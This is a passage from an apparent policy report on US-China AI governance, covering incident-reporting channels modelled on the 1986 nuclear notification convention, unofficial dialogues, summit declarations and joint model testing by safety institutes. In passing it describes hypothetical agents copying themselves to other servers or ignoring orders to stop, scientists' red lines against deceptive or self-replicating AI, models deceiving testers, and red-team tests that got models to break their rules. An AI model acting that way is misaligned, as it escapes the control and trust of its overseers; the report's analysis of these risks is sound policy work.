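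Governments adopted the convention on 26 September, five months after the explosion, and it came into force a month later. The United States, the Soviet Union and China signed it on the first day. The negotiators could build on voluntary guidelines for reporting such accidents, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, had published in 1985. Before Chernobyl, governments had shown little interest in making them binding.

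The convention applies when an accident has released radioactive material, or is likely to, and the material could cross a border and affect another country's safety. The government responsible must notify the countries at risk "forthwith", either directly or through the IAEA. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, followed by information such as the probable cause, the weather and the measures it is taking to protect people. Each country must name a contact point and respond promptly to requests for more information. The convention does not require countries to report accidents with nuclear weapons, although the five main nuclear powers said they would report those voluntarily.

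The text doesn't specify how many hours "forthwith" means or how much radiation requires a report, and it sets no penalty for staying silent. Diplomats could finish it in five months partly because they didn't try to resolve these important questions.

The nuclear notification convention has a mixed record, and few serious accidents have tested it. When a tsunami struck the Fukushima nuclear plant in March 2011, Japan began giving the IAEA information the same day. But the following month South Korea complained that Japan had not warned it before releasing contaminated water into the sea. In 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals in Russia. The Russian authorities denied that one of their nuclear plants was responsible, and no government has accepted responsibility. The levels in Europe were too low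 to threaten health, so the convention may not have required anyone to report the release.

By this standard, Washington and Beijing moved quickly at first, agreeing on an AI incident channel about two months after the Hugging Face break-in. But they had published no operating rules for it by early December, whereas in 1986 governments had a complete text after five months. The nuclear case suggests that it helps to have definitions ready before a disaster creates the political will to adopt them.

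AI incidents will probably be harder to define and trace than nuclear accidents. Sweden could detect fallout on its own territory, and the type of radioactive material and the wind direction pointed to its source. A hospital can see that someone has broken into its network, but the attacker could have used rented servers or hidden its route. The victim of an AI incident therefore depends more on the other country's honesty than Sweden did.

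### Would governments report embarrassing incidents?

A government that reports an accident admits that it failed to supervise one of its companies, and may give its rival an excuse to punish that company. Xiao describes how the Chinese technology company Alibaba banned its staff from using Anthropic's Claude model after China's national vulnerability database reported an alleged backdoor in it. American officials might reasonably fear that a confidential report about a flaw would lead to a public warning and a ban. Chinese officials have similar reasons to worry, since Washington has considered extra security reviews of Chinese models.

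Companies have their own reasons to stay quiet about incidents. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack after the victim had announced it, and confirmed the RubyGems raid after outside researchers had uncovered it.

Elmgren and Koh try to reduce these fears by making the channel voluntary and free of blame. They also think that if the two governments are about equally worried, neither will demand concessions in return for taking part. Confidentiality would help too, because a government could inform its rival without informing journalists and investors. But because the channel is voluntary, officials who find a company's mistake too embarrassing to report can stay silent without breaking any promise.

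Still, hiding an incident is risky when the other side can see its effects. In the hospital example, the Chinese government already knows about the attack and is trying to decide who carried it out. If Washington says nothing, it might avoid some embarrassment, but it could face retaliation for an attack it never ordered. It therefore has a reason to explain, even if its officials don't care about transparency. They would be less eager to explain if the agent belonged to an intelligence agency, and the channel can't do much about that.

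This argument doesn't apply to accidents with no outside victim. If an American company catches an agent copying itself onto another of its own servers, Beijing will probably never find out, so Washington has little reason to tell it. Chinese developers might learn a lot from the case, since their own agents could do the same thing, but a duty officer is unlikely to call about it. Officials might be more willing to discuss it several months later at one of Godek and Elmgren's regular meetings, once the company has fixed the problem and they can leave out its name.

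## What have unofficial dialogues produced, and has any of it reached governments?

American and Chinese experts had been meeting to discuss AI and security for more than four years before their governments first did so in Geneva. The two best-documented series work differently. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), scientists draft and sign public demands. In the dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, security specialists privately discuss scenarios and definitions. Both have produced a good deal of text, but it is hard to show that either has changed what a government did.

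### From principles to proof

Four scientists convened the first IDAIS meeting shortly before the Bletchley summit: Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, now organises the series. The details below on the first four meetings come from IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, and Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes the fifth, the latest as of June 2026.

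| Meeting | Who signed | Main request |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | 19 people, mostly academics | Coordinated global action on AI safety research and governance |
| Beijing, 10–11 March 2024 | 24, including Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, former vice foreign minister Fu Ying and the head of Zhipu AI | Red lines that AI systems should never cross |
| Venice, 5–8 September 2024 | 31, including former Irish president Mary Robinson | Emergency agreements, proof of safety from developers, research on verification |
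| Shanghai, 22–25 July 2025 | 32, including staff of Anthropic and the Chinese developer StepFun | Red lines that outsiders can verify, with an international body to coordinate |
| London, 17–19 April 2026 | The four founders and other scientists and governance experts | A commitment by governments to prevent AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

The Ditchley statement was fairly general, although it already mentioned registering the most capable models. The scientists were more specific in Beijing. They wanted to prohibit systems that could copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, deceive their creators, help build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks.

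The Venice meeting was mostly about how to find out whether a company has crossed a red line, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). Participants proposed requiring developers to demonstrate to their own governments that their systems would stay within the limits. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, which reprints the statement, includes the suggestion that countries could enforce this by refusing market access to companies that ignored global standards. The Shanghai meeting concentrated on models deceiving the people who test them, which makes any demonstration of safety harder to trust.

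The London statement is narrower. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the full text, in which the scientists warned that people with few resources could have some state-level hacking abilities within a year. They asked governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability that would trigger testing before release and, if necessary, a delay. They wanted a legal compact on this because they thought voluntary promises wouldn't be enough. They also asked for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, so that nobody could buy the parts of a dangerous virus by post.

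The London text leaves loss of control until the end. It also asks each leading AI country to build its own ability to test models, which avoids the leaks that joint testing might cause. The scientists' demands had grown more ambitious for three years, but this text came closer to what two suspicious governments might accept.

### What Brookings and Tsinghua do in private

The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue began in October 2019. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), where Xiao is deputy director, reported nine rounds by February 2024 in *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) and 14 by June 2026 in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024) names two private funders, the Berggruen Institute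 and the Minderoo Foundation, and says the teams met in neutral countries. They met online during the pandemic.

Judged by its durability, the dialogue is a success. It has survived a pandemic, two changes of American president and a two-year gap in the official talks. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes this to "mutual interest, not mutual trust". Unofficial experts also had less to lose than officials because they didn't have to justify continuing the talks to a parliament or politburo.

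At the 13th round, in Dubai in November 2025, more than 30 people discussed how to sort AI risks into tiers and how to manage them in specific scenarios, according to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025). The organisers haven't published the scenarios, but an invented one can show their purpose. Suppose an AI agent that runs a military fuel depot starts sending fuel to the wrong bases and ignores instructions to stop. Each side would say how serious this is and what its own armed forces would probably do. The Americans might call it a loss of control because nobody can direct the system any more, while the Chinese might call it an ordinary fault because an engineer can still cut the power. Both groups would then have to explain what they mean by loss of control, which they might never do if they only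 debated whether it was dangerous.

This kind of confusion led to the dialogue's best-known product, a pair of glossaries published in parallel, each written by one team for its own side. Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official who takes part, called them a shared glossary, according to China Daily. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) explains that the American definitions draw on government documents where possible but have no official standing. The first edition appeared on 30 August 2024, almost five years after the dialogue began. For a second batch on AI risks, the two sides proposed 20 terms in Munich in February 2025 and defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The Americans added one more in January 2026.

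Even "weapon" is defined differently by the two sides. The Chinese definition, in Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), divides weapons into offensive and defensive, while the American glossary divides them into lethal and non-lethal. If the two governments agreed that AI could operate "defensive weapons" by itself, they would be using a category that the American glossary doesn't have.

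The difference over *autonomous weapons* matters more. The American glossary follows the Pentagon in defining them as weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves once someone has switched them on, including weapons that a human supervisor can override. But in a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, China's government described the weapons it was worried about as ones that nobody can stop once they have started. A ban on "autonomous weapons" would therefore cover many weapons under the American definition but almost none under the Chinese description, so both countries could sign it while planning to make different changes.

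Some definitions differ widely even within one side, so an American delegation could arrive at talks with two definitions of catastrophic risk. The American team counts a risk as catastrophic if it would permanently harm at least a fifth of a nation's population (almost 70 million people in the United States), or make at least half its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. Under California's 2025 law on advanced AI, the threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

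### The older nuclear glossary

Chinese and American scientists had done something similar for nuclear weapons. In 2008 the US National Academy of Sciences' Committee on International Security and Arms Control and the Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control published a bilingual *Nuclear Security Glossary* of about 1,000 terms. The two groups had been meeting for almost 20 years by then, and language problems had repeatedly hindered their discussions.

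They made a single list together, pairing each English term with a Chinese one. This suited a mature subject, since physicists in both countries already agreed on what enriched uranium was and mostly needed to settle on a translation. The AI teams couldn't do this for a phrase like "loss of control" because specialists still argue about what it means in English.

An agreed translation can also hide a disagreement. *Weishe*, the usual Chinese word for "deterrence", can also cover forcing an opponent to do something, which American strategists call compellence, so even the standard translation may mislead a listener. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua participant in the AI dialogue, told China Daily that the aim was to understand "why we define things differently". Parallel definitions serve that aim better than an agreed translation, but are less useful to an interpreter who has to choose a word quickly.

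The nuclear glossary's effect on governments is uncertain. It gave interpreters and negotiators a reference book, but there is little public evidence of how often officials used it. In 2015 the five main nuclear powers published their own official glossary, after several years of work by a group that China led. The scientists' version may have made this easier. It had at least shown that experts from the two countries could finish such a project without revealing secrets. But the official group negotiated among five governments rather than two and produced a much shorter glossary, so it did not simply copy the scientists' version.

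### What would count as influence?

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, says in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* that unofficial statements, such as those from Ditchley and Beijing, "have informed subsequent official (Track 1) negotiations". The only source it gives is Siddiqui and colleagues' comparison of Chinese and American documents. That study was designed to find subjects on which the two countries agree, so it is weak evidence of what influenced the negotiators. Its lead author, Saad Siddiqui, also works for the Safe AI Forum and signed the Venice and Shanghai statements. The ITU's claim could still be true, but the evidence for it isn't independent of the people who signed such statements.

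Researchers who study other unofficial dialogues call it *transfer* when ideas pass into official talks. Dalia Dassa Kaye's *Talking to the Enemy* (2007), a book from the American research organisation RAND, examines security dialogues in the Middle East and South Asia. Relying heavily on interviews with people involved, she found that the dialogues had few direct effects on policy. They did more to change how participants thought about security, and wider effects could take years.

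Esra Çuhadar's article *Assessing Transfer from Track Two Diplomacy* (2009) compared unofficial Israeli-Palestinian projects on water and Jerusalem. Because both subjects belonged to the same conflict, she could look more closely at why some ideas got further than others. She traced people and proposals from the unofficial meetings into the negotiations. Some reached the negotiations, but an idea could reach the negotiators without shaping an agreement.

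Peter Jones, who wrote the standard book on track two dialogues and has run some himself, treats transfer, the passing of ideas from these dialogues to governments, as something organisers have to plan for. Transfer is also hard to observe, because the meetings are confidential and ministers have little reason to credit academics for their policies.

These studies are limited as evidence. People who have spent years in a dialogue would like to believe it mattered, and nobody can rerun the negotiations without it. The studies also mostly cover regional conflicts, often ones in which official negotiators were waiting for ideas. Between May 2024 and May 2026, apart from the contacts that produced the nuclear statement, the United States and China had no working official dialogue on AI that could receive what unofficial dialogues produced.

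Four kinds of evidence would help to show that unofficial dialogues influenced official AI talks. An unusual phrase might appear in an unofficial text and later in an official one. Someone might attend the unofficial meetings and then brief the negotiators or become a negotiator. The timing would have to fit, though it is easier to rule out influence from timing than to prove it. Officials might also say where they got the idea, which would be the most direct evidence but also the easiest to distort.

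### Testing the nuclear statement

Biden and Xi's promise in Lima to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control is the obvious test of whether unofficial dialogues have reached governments. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue had been discussing AI and national security for five years by then.

The wording of the Lima statement suggests a different source. In 2022 the American, British and French governments declared that they would "maintain human control and involvement" in actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. The Lima statement also refers to maintaining human control, but only over the decision itself, so it looks like a shorter version of the 2022 text. The idea goes back at least to 2021, when the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body set up by Congress, recommended that Washington affirm that only humans can authorise a nuclear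 launch and seek the same promise from Russia and China.

Brookings and Tsinghua's glossary defines "meaningful human control", and the American team had published that definition eleven weeks before the presidents' text. It requires people to make informed, conscious decisions, with enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful, and to use properly tested weapons. The presidents didn't use the definition, which suggests that the glossary may not have shaped their text. The definition would have settled how much the human has to understand, and they may have preferred to leave that question open.

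IDAIS first met in October 2023, so it can't have inspired a policy that Washington announced the year before. Its Beijing red lines also concern AI that helps people build weapons, not AI that launches them. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue began early enough to have influenced the policy, but many other developments in US-China relations after 2019 were also early enough, so timing alone doesn't show that the dialogue did.

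Fu Ying is one of the people who could have carried the idea to government. A former vice foreign minister, she signed the IDAIS statements in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, and was the founding chair of the Tsinghua centre that runs the dialogue with Brookings. She would have known whom to call in the foreign ministry. But that doesn't show that the idea reached officials, and none on either side appears to have credited the dialogue in public.

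The dialogue was therefore probably not the source of the American proposal. It may still have helped on the Chinese side by making the idea familiar to experts whom Beijing later consulted. That would matter because Beijing was the reluctant party. Only Chinese officials could confirm it, and they have said very little about why they agreed.

The Geneva talks in May 2024 are some evidence that unofficial dialogues don't strongly influence governments. By then, Brookings and Tsinghua had held at least nine rounds of dialogue, and IDAIS had met senior officials in Beijing two months earlier. The two governments still arrived with different agendas, so if the unofficial experts had warned them about the mismatch, the warning hadn't resolved it.

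Later cases look more promising, but the dialogues' influence is still hard to establish. In April 2026, the London scientists asked governments to work together against hackers and bioterrorists, and a month later Bessent talked about keeping powerful models away from non-state groups. But the London text mentions AI that can find flaws in every major operating system and browser, which suggests that the scientists were reacting to the same advances in hacking that had alarmed the two governments. In July, Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). IDAIS had discussed that danger with senior Chinese officials in Shanghai a year earlier. But the phrase was already common in writing about AI, so Xi's use of it doesn't show who persuaded him.

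Just before the May 2026 summit, a small group went to China to discuss loss of control over AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* describes its conversations. While the group was still there, an American newspaper confirmed that AI was already on the agenda for the presidents' meeting. If the news had come out a week later, the trip might have wrongly seemed partly responsible for putting AI on the agenda.

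Verification is the clearest test of whether governments have followed IDAIS's lead, because it is a specific and unusual request that the scientists have been making since 2024. As of early December 2026, nothing Washington and Beijing had published about their talks included a way for either side to check the other's claims about AI.

### Who comes to the meetings

One complaint about unofficial dialogues is that the same people keep talking to each other. The signatures on IDAIS statements partly support this. Six people signed all of the first four statements, and 21 of the 32 who signed in Shanghai had signed at least one before. Such a group could agree on more and more while people outside it remained unconvinced. The red lines would be stronger evidence of wider agreement if a Chinese general or an American opponent of regulation had signed them.

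Still, the other 11 were new, and they included people from StepFun and from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-linked body that tests AI models. There are also good reasons to invite people back. Brookings (2025) describes its own dialogue as having consistent teams, and a changing group probably could not have compared definitions for years. Someone who has already explained what "control" means to the Chinese armed forces can discuss something harder at the next meeting. The best arrangement is probably a stable core with several new people each time, especially people who will disagree.

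Chinese participants may also not be independent. Most of them work for universities, companies or institutes that depend on the state's goodwill, and a Chinese professor who publicly contradicted Xi on nuclear weapons would take a serious risk. An agreement between the two groups might then show only what Beijing already permits. Newer Chinese statements fit this reading, since Xiao's proposals and Xi's speeches both stress human control.

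But closeness to the government is also useful. A participant with official contacts can do more to explain how officials in Beijing think, or to get an idea into the foreign ministry, than an independent one whom nobody in power listens to. Experts may also get ahead of official policy. AI Safety in China notes that Zhao Hai, of a state research academy, called at Davos in January 2026 for a return to official AI talks, four months before the presidents agreed to one. His view didn't represent the government's, but it may have indicated what the government could accept.

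American participants have interests too. An Anthropic employee signed the Venice and Shanghai statements, and an adviser to xAI, another American developer, signed the Shanghai one. American participants don't necessarily have better access to their own government, either. IDAIS's account describes meetings with senior Chinese officials in Beijing and Shanghai, and with policymakers in Venice, but none with officials in Washington. If IDAIS's ideas have reached only one of the two governments, a joint policy is unlikely, even if the scientists get on well.

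Finally, the most useful people may not attend. Xiao writes that opportunities for Chinese and American researchers to meet are increasingly limited. Some worry that attending could make later travel harder, harm their reputations, or cause political or regulatory trouble for their employers. A young engineer at an AI company probably knows more than a retired diplomat about how the latest models fail, but also has more to lose from a refused visa.

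Xiao's remedy is to meet online or in third countries, which the Brookings-Tsinghua teams have done from the start. Participation has not obviously declined, since the list of IDAIS signatories grew from 19 to 32 and more than 30 people attended the Dubai meeting. But a list of signatories doesn't show who turned down the invitation. A neutral venue solves only part of the problem, because researchers who fly to Dubai still have to explain the trip to their employers. Governments could help by saying publicly that they want their scientists to attend, which would require less of them than almost anything else on the agenda.

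## Do larger international groups reach first results more easily?

In February 2026 the United States and China, which had not held an official dialogue on AI for 21 months, both endorsed a declaration on AI in New Delhi, along with more than 80 other countries. Governments can apparently endorse statements in a large group that they wouldn't arrange with a rival alone. But the declaration doesn't contain the word "risk", and the governments that have done harder work together, such as testing AI models, have done it without China.

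### Who signed at the four summits

Britain invited China to the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China. New Zealand joined a year later. The signatories agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and they were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They promised little action beyond identifying shared risks, writing their own policies and meeting again in 2024, and they accepted that their approaches "may differ based on national circumstances".

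In Seoul the following May, ten countries and the EU joined a leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU joined a ministers' statement, according to the published texts of the AI Seoul Summit (2024). The summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) lists the United States but not China among the countries that joined. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported that Chinese representatives attended the ministers' meeting but didn't join the agreement.

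The ministers went further than the Bletchley signatories by agreeing to work together on thresholds for "severe" risks, such as a model that could help someone build a chemical weapon or that could evade human oversight. It isn't clear why China didn't join the agreement. China wasn't boycotting the summit, and according to the UK government, the 16 companies that made safety commitments there included one from China.

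The United States and China reversed positions in Paris in February 2025, when China signed the summit's statement and the United States did not. Britain did not sign either. DW (2025) reported that Vice President JD Vance warned there that "excessive regulation" would deter innovation. The British government objected that the text was too vague about global governance and national security. The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) gives a newspaper's count of the signatories, not an official list.

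Both rivals signed again in New Delhi, and so did Russia. An Indian embassy's copy of the AI Impact Summit (2026) declaration lists 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. India's technology ministry reported 88 signatories on 21 February and 91 three days later, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The embassy's list includes Bangladesh but not the other two, so the embassy probably compiled it between those dates.

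| Text | Who joined | United States | China | Most specific point about danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, then New Zealand | Yes | Yes | The most capable models could cause catastrophic harm |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Governments will work on thresholds for severe risks |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 countries, by a newspaper's count | No | Yes | AI should be safe, secure and trustworthy |
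| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 91 countries and organisations | Yes | Yes | Security matters, and companies can take voluntary measures |

In New Delhi the signatories "take note of" six initiatives, a phrase diplomats use for things they have seen but don't necessarily support. The signatories don't mention the thresholds from Seoul. The larger size of the group probably explains only part of this weakening. Britain had organised its summit around the dangers of AI, while India organised its summit around access and economic growth. The American government had also changed.

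### A report that lets scientists disagree

The Bletchley summit also led to a scientific report. A minister told the UK Parliament that this "State of the Science" report, led by Yoshua Bengio, would build a shared understanding of what advanced AI can do and how it could go wrong. An interim version appeared just before the Seoul summit. The first full edition of what became the International AI Safety Report followed in January 2025, and the second in February 2026.

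Governments take part in the AI report by naming someone to an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but Bengio and the other writers decide what to publish. This is much looser than the procedure for the UN's climate reports, where governments approve the summary line by line and one delegation can hold up a sentence for hours. The AI report also makes no policy recommendations, so a government can support it without accepting any particular rule.

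When the experts disagree, the writers describe the disagreement rather than seek wording everyone can accept. The first full edition reported that some experts thought it implausible that humans would lose control of AI in the next several years, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. A Chinese delegate who found the idea abstract and an American who was deeply worried by it could both have found their view there.

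Thirty countries, including the United States and China, named panel members for the first full edition. The United States reportedly declined to back the second, which went ahead with support from about 30 countries and international organisations. A government only had to send an expert to back the report, so its backing doesn't show that it agreed with the findings. Still, the report has given people in rival countries some common terms. Xiao, for example, used its three categories of risk to organise her proposal for talks with Washington.

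### Giving the same test to the same model

In Seoul, ten countries and the EU signed a separate statement on AI safety science, which led to a network of national *AI safety institutes*, government bodies that study and test advanced AI. Germany and Italy signed the statement but didn't join the network at its launch, while Kenya joined without having signed, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). The members are still Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

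American, British and Singaporean testers ran the network's first joint test in October and November 2024, giving the same school maths problems to Llama 3.1, a model that anyone can download. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that the model got 96.4 percent right in the American test but only 89.9 percent in Singapore's. The teams met every week, exchanged their code and read through the model's answers together. They found that their programs picked out the final answer in different ways and set different limits on the length of the model's responses. If a program cuts the model off just before it gives its final answer, it marks the answer wrong even if the working was correct. After the teams fixed the code, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 percent.

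A six-point gap hardly matters on a school maths test, but it could if two governments agreed that any model scoring above 90 percent on a hacking test needs extra safeguards. The same model could score above 90 percent in one country and below it in the other, and each government might suspect the other of cheating. The teams also tried a reading test, in which the Americans wrote more detailed instructions and got a score almost ten points higher than the British. Debugging couldn't settle that difference, because how detailed the instructions should be depends on whether testers want to know what a model usually does or the most it can do.

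The second exercise tested models in different languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and tried to get two openly available models to help with crimes, reveal private information or ignore their rules. The models' safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English. In Mandarin and several other languages, a model sometimes warned that a request was harmful and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway. Singapore tested Mandarin and Australia ran its own check, so the network studied China's main language without Chinese participation.

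The third exercise tested AI agents, including whether they would leak sensitive information or help with fraud. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, agents passed only about 40 percent of the safety tasks in English. The highest overall pass rate for any language was about 57 percent. A few combinations of model and risk reached 60 to 70 percent, compared with about 99 percent in the earlier conversational exercise. This comparison is rough because the two exercises used different models and tasks. The institutes also used other AI models to grade the agents' behaviour, but these grades differed from human reviewers' grades about a quarter of the time and were usually too lenient.

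All three exercises were meant to improve testing methods, not to decide whether a particular model was safe. Several participants also had little control over them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that in the language exercise Kenya marked the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them, but didn't choose the models, define the measures or repeat the test. Singapore built the tools and led the work. One small country therefore did most of the organising, which may be why nine participants could finish the exercise.

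American testers helped lead the first exercise but don't appear among the participants in the next two. The United States stayed in the network, and its institute hosted a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. According to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, members there confirmed a new name that drops the word "safety", the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses CAISI, said the institute would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

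The network published its first guide to good testing in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) covers tests that a computer can mark. It leaves out tests of AI agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and studies of whether a model helps people do something they couldn't do before. Governments worried about runaway agents or bioweapons would need those kinds of tests. The members plan to turn to agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), but they took 20 months from their first meeting to agree on the easier part.

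### Why China is outside the network

No member seems to have given an official reason for China's absence. One explanation is that China had no institute to send. It hadn't joined the Seoul statement that founded the network, and its counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), appeared only in February 2025. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* notes that before then, China's part in the institutes' meetings and joint tests "remained uncertain".

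CnAISDA also has a different role from the institutes in the network. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of existing organisations that mainly represents China abroad and doesn't appear set up to test models itself. This can't fully explain its absence from the network, because Canada and France also built their institutes out of existing organisations, and both are members. Several of CnAISDA's members do test models, including the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, so they could take part in a joint exercise.

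The obstacle is more likely to be political. The founding members were the United States and countries that mostly have close security ties with it, and their institutes share code and testing methods, so they may worry about leaks. That worry would be reasonable for a bioweapons test, but it makes little sense for a test that uses school maths problems and a model that anyone in China can download.

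### What the United Nations has managed

Almost every country belongs to the United Nations, so exclusion isn't a problem there. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed without a vote on the rules for two new bodies (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2026). Neither deals with military AI. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, which will report on the benefits and dangers of AI without telling governments what to do. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments, companies and other groups can compare their approaches.

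Governments agreed on the idea for the dialogue and the panel in September 2024. The UN launched the dialogue in September 2025, and the Assembly appointed the panel's members early in 2026, with the United States voting against. Setting up the panel therefore took about a year and a half. Governments planned to hold the dialogue's first full session in Geneva in July 2026 and discuss a report from the panel there.

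Agreement on military AI is harder to reach. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) says that this summit, like the earlier ones, dealt only with civil uses, so the summit declarations don't cover it. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than ten years under a 1981 treaty on conventional weapons, in a group that works by consensus. They have agreed that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, but in 2025 they were still arguing about whether to describe autonomous weapons as "lethal". Most governments wanted to drop the word, partly because it could leave out weapons that injure people or destroy property. China, the United States, Russia and Israel insisted on keeping it. A large group can therefore get stuck even when the two main rivals agree.

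The General Assembly can vote instead. In December 2025 it decided by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, to hold informal exchanges on other military uses of AI. The United States and Russia voted against, as Bruun and colleagues report, while China neither voted against nor abstained. The exchanges took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026 and were meant for governments to share their views, not to negotiate a text. In *AI in the Military Domain*, Vestner and Cleobury (2026) say the exchanges could lead to a permanent forum, but they expect the great powers' reluctance to make that difficult.

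Several participants in earlier UN meetings on military AI suggested clarifying scope and terminology first, according to UNODA's *Key Takeaways of The Military AI, Peace & Security Dialogues 2025* (2025). American and Chinese experts took years to write their glossaries, and 193 countries would probably take at least as long.

### What a large group gains and loses

A larger group makes agreeing less politically risky for each rival. At the Bletchley summit, Chinese officials could endorse a warning about dangerous AI as one of 28 governments, without appearing to concede to Washington. Two weeks later, Biden and Xi agreed to hold their own talks. The summit may have made that easier, but the presidents' meeting was already planned and AI was an obvious subject for it.

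Large groups also cope better when a member loses interest. The joint tests continued without American testers, and scientists published a second safety report without American backing. By contrast, the US-China dialogue stopped for two years after one round. But the groups that carried on lost influence over the mostly American and Chinese companies that build the most capable models. The nine other institutes can improve how everyone tests models, but they can't make those companies delay a release.

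An organiser who wants a stronger text can publish it without the countries that won't join, as with the Seoul ministers' statement, or put it to a majority vote, as happened at the UN on military AI. But in both cases, at least one of the countries whose cooperation was most necessary hadn't agreed.

Leaving a rival out can also encourage it to build something of its own. *Can't leave China out of AI* (Li and Li, 2024), a November commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, argued that Beijing should not be excluded from setting global norms. In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. Exclusion from the institute network doesn't fully explain this proposal, because China was already calling for an international AI institution within the UN framework in 2023, in a passage that MIRI quotes, before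 the network existed. But Chinese officials can now tell other governments that the network excluded China.

Competing bodies would make testing results harder to trust. Three friendly institutes got different scores when they tested the same model on the same maths problems, until they compared code. If a Shanghai organisation and a Western network never exchanged code, they could disagree for years about whether a model was dangerous without knowing how much of the disagreement came from a badly set limit on answer length.

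Washington and Beijing could avoid some of this by repeating the network's first exercise themselves. They would need a downloadable model, a set of public questions and a few engineers on each side willing to hold weekly calls. CAISI would be the natural American participant, since it grew out of the institute that helped run that exercise. The Chinese government would have to decide which of its testing bodies would take part, and whether its engineers could share their code.

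## Which US-China channels survived earlier crises?

Washington and Beijing have been setting up emergency phone lines since 1998, but in most crises since then Chinese officials haven't taken the first American call. The channel that has survived best is a regular meeting of naval and air force officers, which has resumed after every interruption. These older channels are the closest evidence on how the AI dialogue and the AI incident channel might fare.

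### Three channels in ten years

In March 1996 China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan, and the United States sent two aircraft carriers. The following year, Admiral Joseph Prueher, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told a Chinese naval officer, "I remember wishing I had your telephone number" (Kan 2014, *U.S.-China Military Contacts*).

The US and Chinese defence ministers signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in Beijing on 19 January 1998. "The World and Japan" Database has the full text, *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety* (1998). Officers from the two countries meet once a year for two or three days, taking turns as hosts, with an admiral or general leading each delegation. Smaller working groups study particular problems, and either side can propose a special meeting. The discussions stay private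 apart from an agreed summary. Either government can leave with three months' notice.

Michael Green, who later worked on Asia policy in the White House, recalls the agreement as a way for the American commander in the Pacific to "get through quickly and directly" to his Chinese counterpart. "It didn't work," he told The Christian Science Monitor (*US-China conundrum*, 2023). But the agreement's text contains no phone number or crisis procedure, and Kan describes it as an agreement "to talk about talking", so it's a little unfair to judge it as a failed hotline.

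In April 1998 the US and Chinese foreign ministers announced a hotline, a secure phone link between the two presidents, and it was ready by May.

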